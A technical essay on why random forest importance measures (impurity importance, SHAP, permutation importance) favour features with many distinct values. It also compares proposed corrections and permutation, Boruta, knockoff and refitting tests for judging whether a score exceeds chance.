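A decision tree starts with all its training rows in one group, or node, and repeatedly divides nodes in two. For a label of 0 or 1, the impurity of a node is the variance of its labels, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of 1s. It is 0.25 for an even mix and 0 when all the labels agree. (The Gini index, which many programs use, is twice this number.) Splitting node $t$ into a left part $L$ and a right part $R$ lowers the impurity by

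$$\Delta(t)=I(t)-\frac{n_L}{n_t}\,I(L)-\frac{n_R}{n_t}\,I(R)$$

where $I$ is impurity and $n$ is a number of rows. The algorithm computes this for every possible cutpoint of every feature and keeps the largest. It stops when a node's labels all agree, or when another split would leave a part with fewer rows than the analyst allows. A random forest repeats the procedure for hundreds of trees and considers only a random handful of the features at each split.

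An ordered feature with $k$ distinct values offers $k-1$ cutpoints. Unordered categories, such as genes, can be divided between the two sides in any combination, so $k$ of them offer $2^{k-1}-1$ possible splits. That is one split for two categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare choosing the best of these splits to testing many hypotheses at once, where the best result can look good even if none of the effects is real.

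The effect appears with as few as four patients. If two got the drug and two got the placebo, the impurity is 0.25. Sex and height are both noise features here. Sex divides the patients two and two. One time in three, this separates the drug patients from the placebo patients and lowers the impurity by 0.25. Otherwise each side has one of each, and the split gains nothing. Height has four distinct values and so three cutpoints. It also separates the two groups perfectly one time in three, but in the other cases, splitting off the tallest or shortest patient still gains 0.083. Height's best split therefore gains 0.139 on average, against 0.083 for sex. If both features are available for a split, height gives the larger gain six times in nine, sex does twice, and they tie once. A deep tree has many nodes of about this size.

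The preference persists in large nodes and strengthens with more data. In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) prove that if every feature is noise, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature approaches 1 as the sample grows. Multiplied by the number of rows, the best gain from a categorical feature stays within a fixed range, because the number of possible splits is fixed. The best gain from a continuous feature, scaled the same way, grows without limit, though only about as fast as $\log\log n$, which rises from 1.9 at a thousand rows to 2.6 at a million.

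The bias depends on how evenly the rows are spread over a feature's values, as well as on the number of values. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, note that forests favour genetic markers whose rarer variant is relatively common. A variant that half of people carry still varies within most small nodes, whereas one that 1% carry is usually constant there, so the tree can't split on it. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) describes the bias in terms of entropy, which is high when a feature has many values and the rows are spread evenly over them.

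### Impurity importance, and why its total doesn't shrink

Impurity importance, or MDI, adds up what each feature's splits gained. For feature $k$ in a forest of $T$ trees, it is

$$\text{MDI}(k)=\frac1T\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{t\text{ splits on }k}\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t)$$

so a split near the top of a tree, where $n_t$ is large, counts for more than an equally good one near the bottom.

The total over all features has a simple form. Each split contributes its node's weighted impurity minus the weighted impurities of the two parts. If one of those parts splits again, its impurity comes back with the opposite sign and cancels. In a single tree, all that remains is

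$$\sum_k \text{MDI}(k)=I(\text{root})-\sum_{\text{leaves }\ell}\frac{n_\ell}{n}\,I(\ell)$$

If the tree grows until every leaf is pure, the last sum is zero and the total equals the variance of the label in the tree's sample. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, points this out for data with only noise features. If the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total is therefore about 0.25, whether there are a hundred rows or a million, and all of it is divided among the noise features.

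In the simulation with four binary noise features and 1,000 rows, the expected total was only 0.00375. The trees stopped at 16 cells of about 62 rows each because no feature could divide the cells further. Adding one noise column with a different value in every row would let the trees finish dividing the cells, and the total would rise 67-fold.

Noise features also receive importance when other features are informative. Li and Melikechi study a numerical label that is the sum of an effect of a continuous feature $X$, an effect of a binary feature $Z$, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. They consider fully grown trees and assume that $Z$'s effect is strong enough for the tree to split on it first. After that split, $Z$ is constant in each part, so the tree makes all the remaining splits on $X$. As the sample grows, $Z$'s importance approaches the variance of its own effect, and $X$'s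 approaches the variance of its effect plus $\sigma^2$. When the two effects and the noise each have variance 1, $X$ gets two thirds of the importance and $Z$ one third, although they matter equally. The theorem also covers an $X$ with no effect, whose importance approaches $\sigma^2$. With enough data, this $X$ outranks $Z$ whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds the variance of $Z$'s effect.

### What larger leaves can do

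The way to lower the total is to stop the trees earlier. Li and colleagues prove how much this helps. If $G_0$ is the total impurity importance of all the noise features in a tree, then

$$E\Bigl[\sup_{\text{trees}}G_0\Bigr]\le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where $d$ is the maximum depth, $m$ is the minimum number of rows in a leaf, $n$ is the number of rows, $p$ is the number of features and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The supremum is over every tree with that depth and leaf size, so the bound holds however the algorithm chooses its splits. The proof assumes uniformly distributed features, noise features that are independent of each other and of the informative ones, a bounded signal and normally distributed noise.

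The bound comes from counting the possible nodes. Each node is a box in the space of feature values, made by at most $d$ successive splits, and at most about $(np)^d$ such boxes contain different sets of rows. The largest of $K$ chance gains grows only as fast as $\log K$, so taking $K = (np)^d$ gives the factor $d\log(np)$. The denominator comes from the size of a chance gain, which is of order $1/m$ in a node of at least $m$ rows. If all the features are categorical with a limited number of categories, $\log(np)$ drops to $\log p$, because extra rows then create no new cutpoints.

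Since $C$ is unknown, the bound can't be used to predict a score, but it does show an analyst that adding rows helps only if the leaves grow too. With 50 features, balanced trees and leaves of five rows, going from 1,000 to 100,000 rows more than doubles the bound. If the minimum leaf size is $\sqrt n$ instead, the same increase in data cuts the bound to about a quarter. When $m$ is 1, the bound is larger than the variance of a binary label and so rules nothing out, which is consistent with the result for pure leaves.

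Li and colleagues also checked this on 200 simulated rows with one informative binary feature. As they raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50, the importance of the four noise features fell sharply.

### One informative feature among five

Most later studies of the problem use a design by Strobl and colleagues with 120 rows and five independent features. $X_1$ is normally distributed, and $X_2$ to $X_5$ have 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally likely categories. In the null case, the label is a fair coin toss. In the power case, the label is 1 with probability $0.5-r$ for one value of $X_2$ and $0.5+r$ for the other, and the remaining four features are noise.

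Loecher reran this design 100 times, with 400 trees per forest, and added SHAP. In the null case, both impurity importance and SHAP gave higher scores to the continuous feature and the features with many categories than to the binary one, though the bias was weaker for SHAP. Loecher's earlier paper reports that in the power case with $r=0.15$, $X_2$, the only informative feature, still had the lowest average impurity importance of the five, just slightly above its null-case value.

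A short calculation helps explain this. The two values of $X_2$ have label rates of 0.35 and 0.65, so $X_2$ explains $0.15^2=0.0225$ of the label's variance of 0.25. If a tree split on $X_2$ only once, at the top, $X_2$ would get about 9% of the total importance. The four noise features would share the other 91%, an average of about 23% each.

Strobl and colleagues also tested permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy on out-of-bag rows after shuffling a feature's values. Noise features scored close to zero on average, because patterns that a tree finds by chance don't help it predict rows it hasn't seen. But the scores varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so it can easily rank first in a single analysis. Trees use that feature more often and closer to the root, so shuffling it changes more predictions, for better or worse.

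The remedy that Strobl and colleagues propose is to change how the trees grow. A conditional inference forest first chooses a feature by testing its association with the label, with a test that allows for the number of categories, and only then looks for a cutpoint. The table shows how often permutation importance ranked $X_2$ first over 1,000 runs:

| Type of forest | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.10$ | $r=0.15$ | $r=0.20$ |
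|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Conditional inference, rows drawn without replacement | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With the weakest signal, the ordinary forest was no better than guessing, which would be right one time in five. It also made worse predictions. With $r=0.20$, its error rate was 40%, compared with 34% for the conditional inference forest and a best possible rate of 30%. The conditional inference forest was slower, taking 5 to 8 seconds on a dataset of 876 rows, while the ordinary forest took about 0.2 seconds.

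Drawing the rows without replacement matters too. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws with replacement, so some rows appear several times in a tree's sample and others not at all. This adds random variation to the chance association already in the original rows. In a chi-squared test of independence, it roughly doubles the expected test statistic, however large the sample. For a binary feature, the average rises from 1 to 2, still below the 5% threshold of 3.8. For a feature with 20 categories, it rises from 19 to 38, well above the threshold of 30. Bootstrap sampling therefore favors features with many categories even when each tree selects features by a fair test.

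### Passenger 42

Loecher's random forest for the Titanic data predicts survival from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. For passenger 42, SHAP ranked passenger ID as the second-largest influence on the predicted chance of survival, and ticket class as the smallest of the four.

No one knows the true contribution of each feature in this dataset, but Loecher has a good argument that the number contributes nothing. Randomly scrambling the numbers, which makes them meaningless, barely changed the distribution of their SHAP scores.

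The score for age is also inflated because age has many distinct values, but part of the score reflects a modest real influence on survival. Removing obvious identifiers from the data won't correct the scores of the remaining features.

### A ranking test with fifty features

To compare corrections, most of these papers use a harder test that Li and colleagues designed. There are 50 independent features, and the $j$th takes the values $0,1,\dots,j$ with equal probability, so the first has two values and the last has 51. Five of the first ten features, chosen at random, are informative. The label is 1 with probability

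$$P(Y=1)=\text{logistic}\Bigl(\tfrac25\sum_{j\in S}\tfrac{x_j}{j}-1\Bigr)$$

where $S$ is the set of informative features. Each method ranks all 50 features, and its result is the AUC, the probability that a random informative feature gets a higher score than a random noise feature. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The five informative features together explain only about 2.5% of the label's variance, and even the best possible classifier would be right only about 56% of the time. In a tree with pure leaves, the importance scores add up to all of the label's variance, so nearly all of the total importance is noise.

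Impurity importance gets an AUC of 0.12 in Li and colleagues' version of the test and 0.10 in Loecher's. A method that ignored the labels and ranked the features by number of distinct values would get 0.06. So on these data, impurity importance does little more than rank features by how many distinct values they have.

The signal is strong enough to find, however. By my calculation, ranking the features by their correlation with the label would give an AUC of about 0.97 with 2,000 rows and 0.88 with 1,000. Correlation has an advantage here because every informative feature has a steady upward effect, and it would miss the kinds of pattern that forests are good at finding. It is still a useful baseline for the corrections.

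### Correcting impurity importance

Keeping the trees but computing each split's impurity decrease on the out-of-bag rows works badly as a correction, with an AUC of 0.18 in Li and colleagues' test. Even on out-of-bag rows, a split on a noise feature appears to reduce the variance by the $\sigma^2/N$ from the section on sample size. This bias is largest in the small nodes at the bottom of a deep tree, where most splits on noise features occur.

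Loecher removes this bias by multiplying each node's impurity by $N/(N-1)$, the standard correction for estimating a variance from a sample. In Loecher's version of the test, this correction alone raises the AUC of the out-of-bag measure from 0.28 to 0.66. With the same correction, a measure that averages the training and out-of-bag impurities and penalises differences between their label rates reaches an AUC of 0.92.

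Li and colleagues correct the bias differently. They start from the fact, shown in the section on sample size, that impurity importance is the average of credit times label over the training rows. In the example with four patients, suppose that height separates the two drug patients, who have label 1, from the two placebo patients, who have label 0. The split moves the prediction from 0.5 to 1 for the drug patients and to 0 for the placebo patients, so the credits are +0.5 and −0.5. The average of credit times label is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, the full impurity decrease.

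Their measure, MDI-oob, takes the same average over the out-of-bag rows, where the products for a noise feature cancel out. Its AUC is 0.76, compared with 0.12 for ordinary impurity importance from the same forests.

Li and Melikechi propose a simpler method that adds a tiny random number to every categorical value before fitting the forest, so that a binary feature has as many cutpoints as a continuous one. In their simulations with 200 rows, 25 continuous features and 25 binary ones, this raised a random forest's AUC from 0.80 to 0.94 when the features were independent and their effects linear. An out-of-bag correction reached 0.92. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.84 with the same change. In data on 306 bladder cancer patients, adding the random numbers moved cancer stage, a well-established predictor of survival, from a median rank of 36th among 425 features to first.

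This method makes the scores of noise features comparable with each other, but it doesn't bring them to zero. The importances in a tree with pure leaves still add up to the label's total variance. Adding the random numbers only gives the binary features an equal share of the importance that comes from noise. The AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A method that gave every noise feature 0.09 and every informative one 0.10 would have a perfect AUC. The AUCs in this section therefore show which corrections are good for ranking features, but determining whether one feature's score is distinguishable from zero requires other evidence.

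### SHAP on out-of-bag rows

SHAP scores depend on the fitted trees, so they inherit the trees' bias towards features with many values. They also depend on which rows the analyst scores. The choice of rows made almost no difference to the mean absolute score in the earlier example of a lookup table with well-filled cells, because one row's label hardly affects the output for its cell. It matters more when trees have pure leaves. Every tree that trained on passenger 42 puts that passenger in a leaf where everyone has the same outcome, and splits on the identification number help to do this. The contributions from those splits all push the prediction towards passenger 42's actual outcome, so they add up across the forest. In the trees that didn't train on passenger 42, the contributions depend on the outcomes of passengers with nearby numbers, so their direction varies from tree to tree and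 many of them cancel.

Loecher's results fit this explanation. SHAP has an AUC of 0.56 when each tree scores only the rows it trained on, 0.66 when it scores all rows, and 0.73 when it scores only its out-of-bag rows. The improvement is limited because a noise feature's absolute scores stay above zero whichever rows are scored.

### Shrinking a feature's scores by a regression slope

The sample-splitting correction from the section on sample size is Loecher's. It has five steps:

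1. Divide the rows at random into two parts, A and B, and fit a forest to each.
2. Compute SHAP scores for the rows in B with the forest fitted to B. These are the in-sample scores.
3. Compute SHAP scores for the same rows with the forest fitted to A. These are the out-of-sample scores.
4. For each feature $j$, regress the out-of-sample scores on the in-sample scores to get a slope $\beta_j$.
5. Multiply the feature's in-sample scores by $\beta_j$.

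The slope should be near 1 for an informative feature and near 0 for a noise feature. In a run of the five-feature design with 240 rows and $r=0.25$, the regression explained 91% of the variance of the out-of-sample scores for $X_2$ and no more than 5% for any noise feature. A version that takes less computation fits only one forest and uses each tree's training and out-of-bag rows in place of the two parts.

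In the fifty-feature test, shrinking raises the AUC from 0.66 to 0.89, but it doesn't set noise scores to exactly zero. A regression that explains 5% of the variance can have a slope of about 0.2, which would leave a fifth of the original score. The slope can also be negative by chance, which reverses the sign of all the feature's local scores. Because each feature has one slope, a feature that matters a lot for a few rows and is noise for the rest gets the same correction in every row.

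After shrinking, a row's scores no longer add up to the difference between its prediction and the average. Loecher suggests restoring this by multiplying all of the row's scores by

$$\gamma=\frac{\sum_j\phi_j}{\sum_j\beta_j\phi_j}$$

Rescaling can make the scores far too large when those of the informative features nearly cancel. Suppose two informative features have scores of 0.10 and −0.10 with slopes of 1, and a noise feature has a score of 0.05 with a slope of 0.05. The numerator is 0.05 and the denominator is 0.0025, so $\gamma$ is 20. The rescaled scores of the informative features are 2 and −2, although the prediction is only 0.05 from the average. I would use the unscaled scores to rank features and check the size of $\gamma$ before presenting a rescaled explanation of a single prediction.

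### Adding imaginary rows to the leaves

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, by Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, appeared in October 2026 and takes a different approach. It asks how much a SHAP score could change if the training data had contained a few more rows with unknown labels. If a leaf has $N$ rows, of which $n_1$ have label 1, its output is $n_1/N$. After $m$ unlabelled rows join it, the output could be anywhere from

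$$\frac{n_1}{N+m}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{n_1+m}{N+m}$$

A leaf with a single row of label 1 outputs 1, and one extra row could lower that to 0.5. A leaf with 50 rows, 30 of them with label 1, outputs 0.6, and one extra row could move that only to 0.588 or 0.608.

The analyst chooses the number of extra rows, and Zhu and colleagues use two. The splits stay fixed, so each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. To find the lowest possible score, the method adds the rows one at a time, each to the leaf where it lowers the score most. This is optimal because each further row in the same leaf has less effect than the one before. To find the highest, the method adds each row to the leaf where it raises the score most. In a forest, each extra row joins one leaf in every tree.

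A feature's pessimistic score is the smallest absolute value in its interval for each row, averaged over the rows. If an interval includes zero, that row contributes nothing. Noise features with many values tend to produce small leaves, which have wide intervals, so their scores fall the most. In a rerun of the five-feature design, the pessimistic score reduced the importance of the noise features with many categories.

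The intervals are a reasonable guide to how stable a score is. On four real datasets, Zhu and colleagues refitted forests to 100 bootstrap samples and compared the range of each feature's SHAP scores with the width of its interval. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.92.

However, stability does not guarantee accuracy on new data, and the paper says explicitly that the pessimistic score is not an out-of-sample check. The method takes the splits as given, so it does not test the choice of feature, where the bias begins. It also has less effect when the leaves are large. Two extra rows can lower the output of a one-row leaf from 1 to 0.33, but that of a 20-row leaf only from 1 to 0.91. An informative feature that affects few rows may also depend on small leaves, and the pessimistic score will then penalise it too.

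### Two benchmarks that disagree

Loecher and Zhu and colleagues both used the fifty-feature test to compare versions of SHAP, and their rankings conflict. Shrinking is the best version in Loecher's table and the worst in the other, where it does worse than leaving the scores alone. Here are the results alongside those of Li and colleagues for fully grown trees:

| | Li and colleagues | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
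|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Repetitions | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| Minimum leaf size | 1 | 1 | not given for this test |
| Features tried per split | 10 | 3 | not given |
| AUC of SHAP | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| AUC of SHAP, out-of-bag | – | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| AUC of SHAP, shrunk | – | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| AUC of SHAP, pessimistic | – | – | 0.83 |
| AUC of permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.65 | – |
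| AUC of impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.10 | – |

Five repetitions are very few, and each has only five informative features. The AUC from one repetition therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.12, and an average over five has one of about 0.055. The two results for shrinking, 0.89 and 0.79, differ by less than two standard errors. The four versions of SHAP in the last column differ by at most 0.06. They probably share the same five datasets, which would make comparisons between them more precise than these standard errors imply, but the paper gives no standard errors for the differences, so their order could be due to chance.

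The difference for plain SHAP is harder to attribute to luck, since 0.82 is almost three standard errors above 0.66. Part of it probably comes from the choice of rows. Zhu and colleagues average their scores over test rows, which none of the trees trained on, while Loecher's plain SHAP mixes training and out-of-bag rows. Their 0.82 is therefore more comparable to Loecher's out-of-bag result of 0.73, and with five repetitions, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

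Leaf size may also explain some of this. In their other experiments, Zhu and colleagues chose a minimum leaf size of 5, 10 or 20. Li and colleagues found that raising the minimum from 1 to 100 increased the AUC of SHAP from 0.55 to 0.68, and that of impurity importance from 0.12 to 0.63. If Zhu and colleagues used larger leaves here as well, their plain SHAP scores had less bias for shrinking to correct. Shrinking with two forests also leaves each forest with only half of the rows. On the correlation yardstick, halving 2,000 rows lowers the AUC from 0.97 to 0.88. When the bias is small, shrinking could therefore easily do worse than no correction.

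The two papers may also use the same name for different scores. Loecher's out-of-bag result is for SHAP computed only on out-of-bag rows, with no shrinking. Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as a "smoothed" score based on training and out-of-bag rows, which sounds like Loecher's less computationally demanding version of shrinking. If so, their best result of 0.85 is for a form of shrinking, and the two papers disagree much less than it appears from their tables.

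The number of rows in Loecher's test is uncertain. Loecher's earlier paper gives the same AUCs, to two decimal places, for plain SHAP, out-of-bag SHAP, permutation importance and impurity importance, but describes the data as having 1,000 rows, half as many as in the 2023 paper. Doubling the sample would be very unlikely to leave all four unchanged. Either one of the descriptions is wrong, or the 2023 paper reused the four older results and computed only the shrunk score on new data. If it reused them, part of shrinking's advantage could come from having twice as many rows.

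The results for permutation importance have a similar problem. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions of it in popular software. The definitions differ in whether they measure the loss of accuracy for single trees or for the whole forest, and on out-of-bag rows or on a separate test set. They don't converge to the same quantity as the sample grows, so the 0.49 and the 0.65 may not measure the same thing. Li and colleagues give a simpler reason for the low scores: shuffling a feature can't reduce a forest's accuracy much if the forest has barely any accuracy to begin with.

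I don't think these papers show whether shrinking is better or worse than out-of-bag scoring. An experiment to find out would run both papers' methods on the same hundred datasets, with minimum leaf sizes of 1 and 10, and score the training and test rows separately. It should also include the plain correlation ranking, because none of the SHAP scores in either table did better than my estimate for correlation with the same stated number of rows.

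## Comparing a score with what chance would give

A better ranking of the features doesn't show how many of the top ones are noise. To judge a single score, an analyst needs the null distribution, which is the spread of scores that the same procedure gives when the feature has no relation to the label. A score is evidence of a relation only if chance would rarely produce one as large. Several procedures estimate the null distribution, but they differ in how much computation they need and in which definition of "no relation" they use.

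### Independence from the label, or independence given the other features

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will die, and records each patient's age and whether their hair is grey. Patients with grey hair have a higher risk of death because older people are more likely to have it, but among patients of the same age it makes no difference. Grey hair and death are therefore dependent, but conditionally independent given age, so a test of independence should flag grey hair unless the test conditions on age.

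A conditional test can miss informative features that duplicate each other. If the hospital records year of birth as well as age, neither adds information once the other is known, so the test may flag neither, even if they are the best predictors available. Raskutti and colleagues construct a case like this, where one feature is an exact function of another. Analysts should remove duplicates before running a conditional test.

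A Shapley value based on prediction error matches neither hypothesis, because it credits grey hair in the orders where grey hair is added before age. *MinShap* (2026) takes the minimum over orders instead of the average. This minimum is zero exactly when the feature is independent of the label given all the other features, provided that the dependencies in the data reflect the causal structure and none cancel by coincidence.

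### Shuffling the label and refitting

The most general procedure works with any model and any score:

1. Fit the model to the real data and compute every feature's score.
2. Shuffle the label column, refit the model and compute the scores again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are $B$ shuffles.
4. For each feature, count the shuffles, $b$, that gave it a score at least as high as the real one. Signed scores need absolute values here.

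The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The added 1s count the real labels as one more arrangement. If the label is independent of the features, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so $p$ is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The simpler fraction $b/B$ gives a p-value of zero to any feature whose real score is higher than all its shuffled scores. With 100 noise features and 100 shuffles, about one feature would get a p-value of zero by chance, and no later correction could remove it.

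Altmann, Tolosi and colleagues introduced this test for random forests in *Permutation importance* (2010). They gave each feature its own null distribution. This corrects for the forest's preference for features with many values, because those features also score highly when the labels are shuffled. In data on 355 HIV sequences, two variable regions of a virus protein, V1 and V2, looked equally relevant to how the virus enters cells when measured by impurity importance, but only V2 looked relevant after the correction.

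They also tested the method on 31 noise features with 2 to 32 categories, using 1,000 rows and 100 repeats, and reported that no feature was significant at the 5% level. This presumably refers to the typical p-value, since a valid test would put about 155 of the 3,100 p-values below 0.05. The experiment shows that the preference for features with many categories is gone, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate.

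Shuffling the label tests a stronger hypothesis than an analyst usually intends. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* describes it as the global null, in which the label is independent of all the features together. Grey hair would get a low p-value, because shuffling breaks every feature's link with death, including that of grey hair. Shuffling also removes the effects of strong informative features, and noise features get larger chance scores without those effects. This makes the test too strict, so it can miss weak effects.

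### Judging the four-feature example

With random labels, the scores of Davila-Pena and colleagues have a standard deviation of 0.016, as derived in the section on sample size. An analyst who had chosen one feature in advance could use a 5% threshold of 1.96 × 0.016 = 0.031. Testing four features makes a false positive more likely, so a family-wise threshold, which limits the probability of even one false positive, has to be higher. Dividing 5% by four gives 1.25% per feature, which corresponds to 2.5 standard deviations, or about 0.04. The table's eight scores come in mirrored pairs, so they count as four tests.

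The largest published score, 0.023, is well below that.

The threshold also limits what the simulation can detect. A feature that raised the probability of label 1 from 0.45 to 0.55 would have a true score of 0.05, but its estimated score would pass the threshold only about three times in four.

### Why the 0.042 for $X_4$ remains undecided

In the three-valued simulation, the noise feature $X_4$ scored 0.042 at the value 0. That is just above 0.04, but this design spreads the rows over 81 cells instead of 16, and its noise scores have a larger standard deviation, roughly 0.018. To be distinguishable from chance, a score chosen in advance would need to exceed 0.035, and the largest of all 12 scores in the table would need to exceed about 0.05. The score of 0.042 is therefore distinguishable from chance only if the analyst chose it before seeing the table.

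The 0.018 is a calculated value, and the calculation is rough for such small cells. Checking it against a measured spread would require repeating the simulation, because the single run by Davila-Pena and colleagues doesn't provide one. Shuffling the labels wouldn't be a good substitute, because it would remove the effects of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and raise the standard deviation to about 0.021. An analyst who didn't know how the data were generated could shuffle only the $X_4$ column and refit the model, which works here because $X_4$ is independent of the other features.

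The same question applies to the COVID-19 results of Davila-Pena and colleagues. They plotted the total influence for each of 17 feature values and three outcomes, 51 totals in all, then looked for totals that differed "noticeably from zero" and reported the individual scores behind some of them. A fair threshold has to allow for all 51 totals. An analyst could find one by repeatedly shuffling the three outcome columns together and refitting the three forests, then dividing each total by its own standard deviation across the shuffles and recording the largest scaled total from each round.

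### How many shuffles a hundred features require

At the 5% level, 100 noise features would give about five false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+B)$, which means

$$\frac{1}{1+B}\le\frac{0.05}{100}\quad\Rightarrow\quad B\ge1{,}999$$

With exactly 1,999 shuffles, a feature passes only if its actual score is higher than its score in every shuffle. With 9,999, it can still pass if up to four shuffles give a score as high or higher. At the speed of Davila-Pena and colleagues' random-label run, 1,999 refits would take 17 days, though they can run in parallel.

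Altmann and colleagues recommend only 50 to 100 shuffles, because they fit a normal, lognormal or gamma curve to the null scores and read the p-value from the curve. Small p-values therefore depend on a part of the curve where there are usually no null scores. Under a normal distribution, a score with a p-value of 0.0005 lies 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and 50 shuffles rarely produce one that high. Using 50 shuffles also leaves an error of about 10% in the estimated standard deviation. If the estimate is 10% too low, the true false-positive rate at that threshold is three times the nominal rate.

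A method that needs less computation is to record the largest score among all 100 features in each shuffle and compare every real score with those maxima. The resulting p-values already account for testing 100 features, so 999 shuffles are enough. The scores have to be on a common scale first, or the features with many distinct values will produce all the maxima.

The number of shuffles needed also depends on which error rate is being controlled. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when confirming a finding and the false discovery rate when exploring. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the flagged features. The usual procedure for controlling it, Benjamini–Hochberg, relaxes the threshold as more features pass. If ten of the 100 features score higher than in every shuffle, each needs a p-value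 of only 0.005, which 199 shuffles can reach.

### Competing with shuffled copies of the features

Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki published in 2010, shuffles the features instead of the label. It adds a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow feature, and fits a model to the originals and copies together. An original gets a hit if it scores higher than every copy. After many rounds with new copies, Boruta keeps features whose hit rate is significantly above one half, drops those significantly below it and tests the rest in further rounds. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) uses a version of Boruta to find which features matter for classifying researchers.

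A noise feature competing with $l$ equivalent noise features comes first with probability $1/(l+1)$. *When Features Beat Noise* (2025) uses this fact for a related test and checks the rate on data with shuffled labels. Testing a hit rate against one half is less strict than this probability suggests, because the rounds all use the same labels and so are not independent trials. Suppose all the features are noise with the same distribution, and the model adds no randomness of its own. The best original and the best copy then have the same distribution of scores. In half of all datasets, the best original has a hit rate above one half, and enough rounds will make that rate significant. A forest's own randomness lowers this figure, but running more rounds can't show whether a feature matched the labels by chance. To measure the real error rate, an analyst would have to shuffle the labels many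 times, run the complete procedure each time and count how often it keeps any feature.

The comparison also depends on the importance measure. With impurity importance, the highest-scoring shuffled copy will usually be one with many distinct values. In the five-feature design of Strobl and colleagues, the informative binary feature scored below all four noise features on average, so a shuffled copy of the 20-category feature would usually score higher than the informative feature.

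Shuffling a column removes its association with the other features as well as with the label. Boruta's null hypothesis is therefore that the feature is unrelated to both, so grey hair would often score higher than its shuffled copies even though it adds no information about the label beyond what age provides.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, generated without using the label, that keep the correlations between features. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff of grey hair would therefore be as closely correlated with age as the real feature is. If grey hair scores higher than its knockoff by more than chance would explain, it must contain information about death that age doesn't. The null hypothesis is therefore that the feature is independent of the label given the other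 features.

Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, set out the procedure, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015. The analyst fits a model to originals and knockoffs together and computes $W_j$, the importance of feature $j$ minus that of its knockoff. For a noise feature, the sign of $W_j$ is a coin toss, so the number of large negative values estimates the number of large positive values that arose by chance. To keep the false discovery rate below $q$, the analyst selects every feature with $W_j\ge T$, where $T$ is the smallest $t$ for which

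$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

The numerator is at least 1, so the method selects either at least $1/q$ features or none. At $q = 5\%$, the minimum is 20, so the method can't select any features in the four-feature example.

This limit may explain why two knockoff methods gave the same counts at the 5% and 1% levels in a simulation in *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025). The simulation had 19 features, seven of them noise. Over ten runs, knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected all 12 informative features every time but also made 21 false selections. Knockoffs from a neural network made eight false selections and missed an informative feature five times. With 19 features, the formula above could not have selected anything at either level, so the simulation presumably used a common variant without the 1 in the numerator. At both levels, that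 variant allows no negative value as large as the threshold, so the selections are the same. It selects about one noise feature per run on average. The normal knockoffs selected about twice as many, perhaps because several of the features were not normally distributed.

Knockoffs need only one model fit, but the analyst has to know or estimate the joint distribution of the features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) expresses doubt that knockoffs match the original distribution in most realistic cases. Almost any importance measure can be used if it treats the original features and their knockoffs alike. For example, the methods compared in *GRIP2* (2026) include SHAP scores combined with knockoffs.

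### Refitting without the feature

Another way to test for independence given the other features is to remove the feature, refit the model and compare the two models' losses on unseen rows. This is called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". Its null hypothesis is that the best possible model predicts equally well without the feature. Testing 100 features this way requires fitting 101 models.

Results vary with how the rows are split into training and test sets, so analysts often repeat the split. The repeats share rows, so an ordinary t-test understates the uncertainty. Burk and colleagues' software uses a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the factor $1/K$ in the variance of an average over $K$ splits with $1/K$ plus the ratio of test rows to training rows. With 25 splits that each hold out a tenth of the data, the correction nearly doubles the standard error.

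Permutation importance, which shuffles the feature and keeps the fitted model, takes much less compute than refitting, but it measures something different. In the drug trial from the first section, for example, removing smoking and refitting leaves a table with only age. Both age groups got the drug exactly half of the time, so the new classifier always returns 0.5.

| Increase in squared error | Training patients | New patients |
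|---|---|---|
| Shuffle smoking, keep the classifier | 0.010 | 0 |
| Remove smoking and refit | 0.005 | −0.005 |

For new patients, shuffling a noise feature makes no difference on average, because its shuffled values are as useful as the original ones. Refitting gives a negative score because the classifier performed better without the smoking feature.

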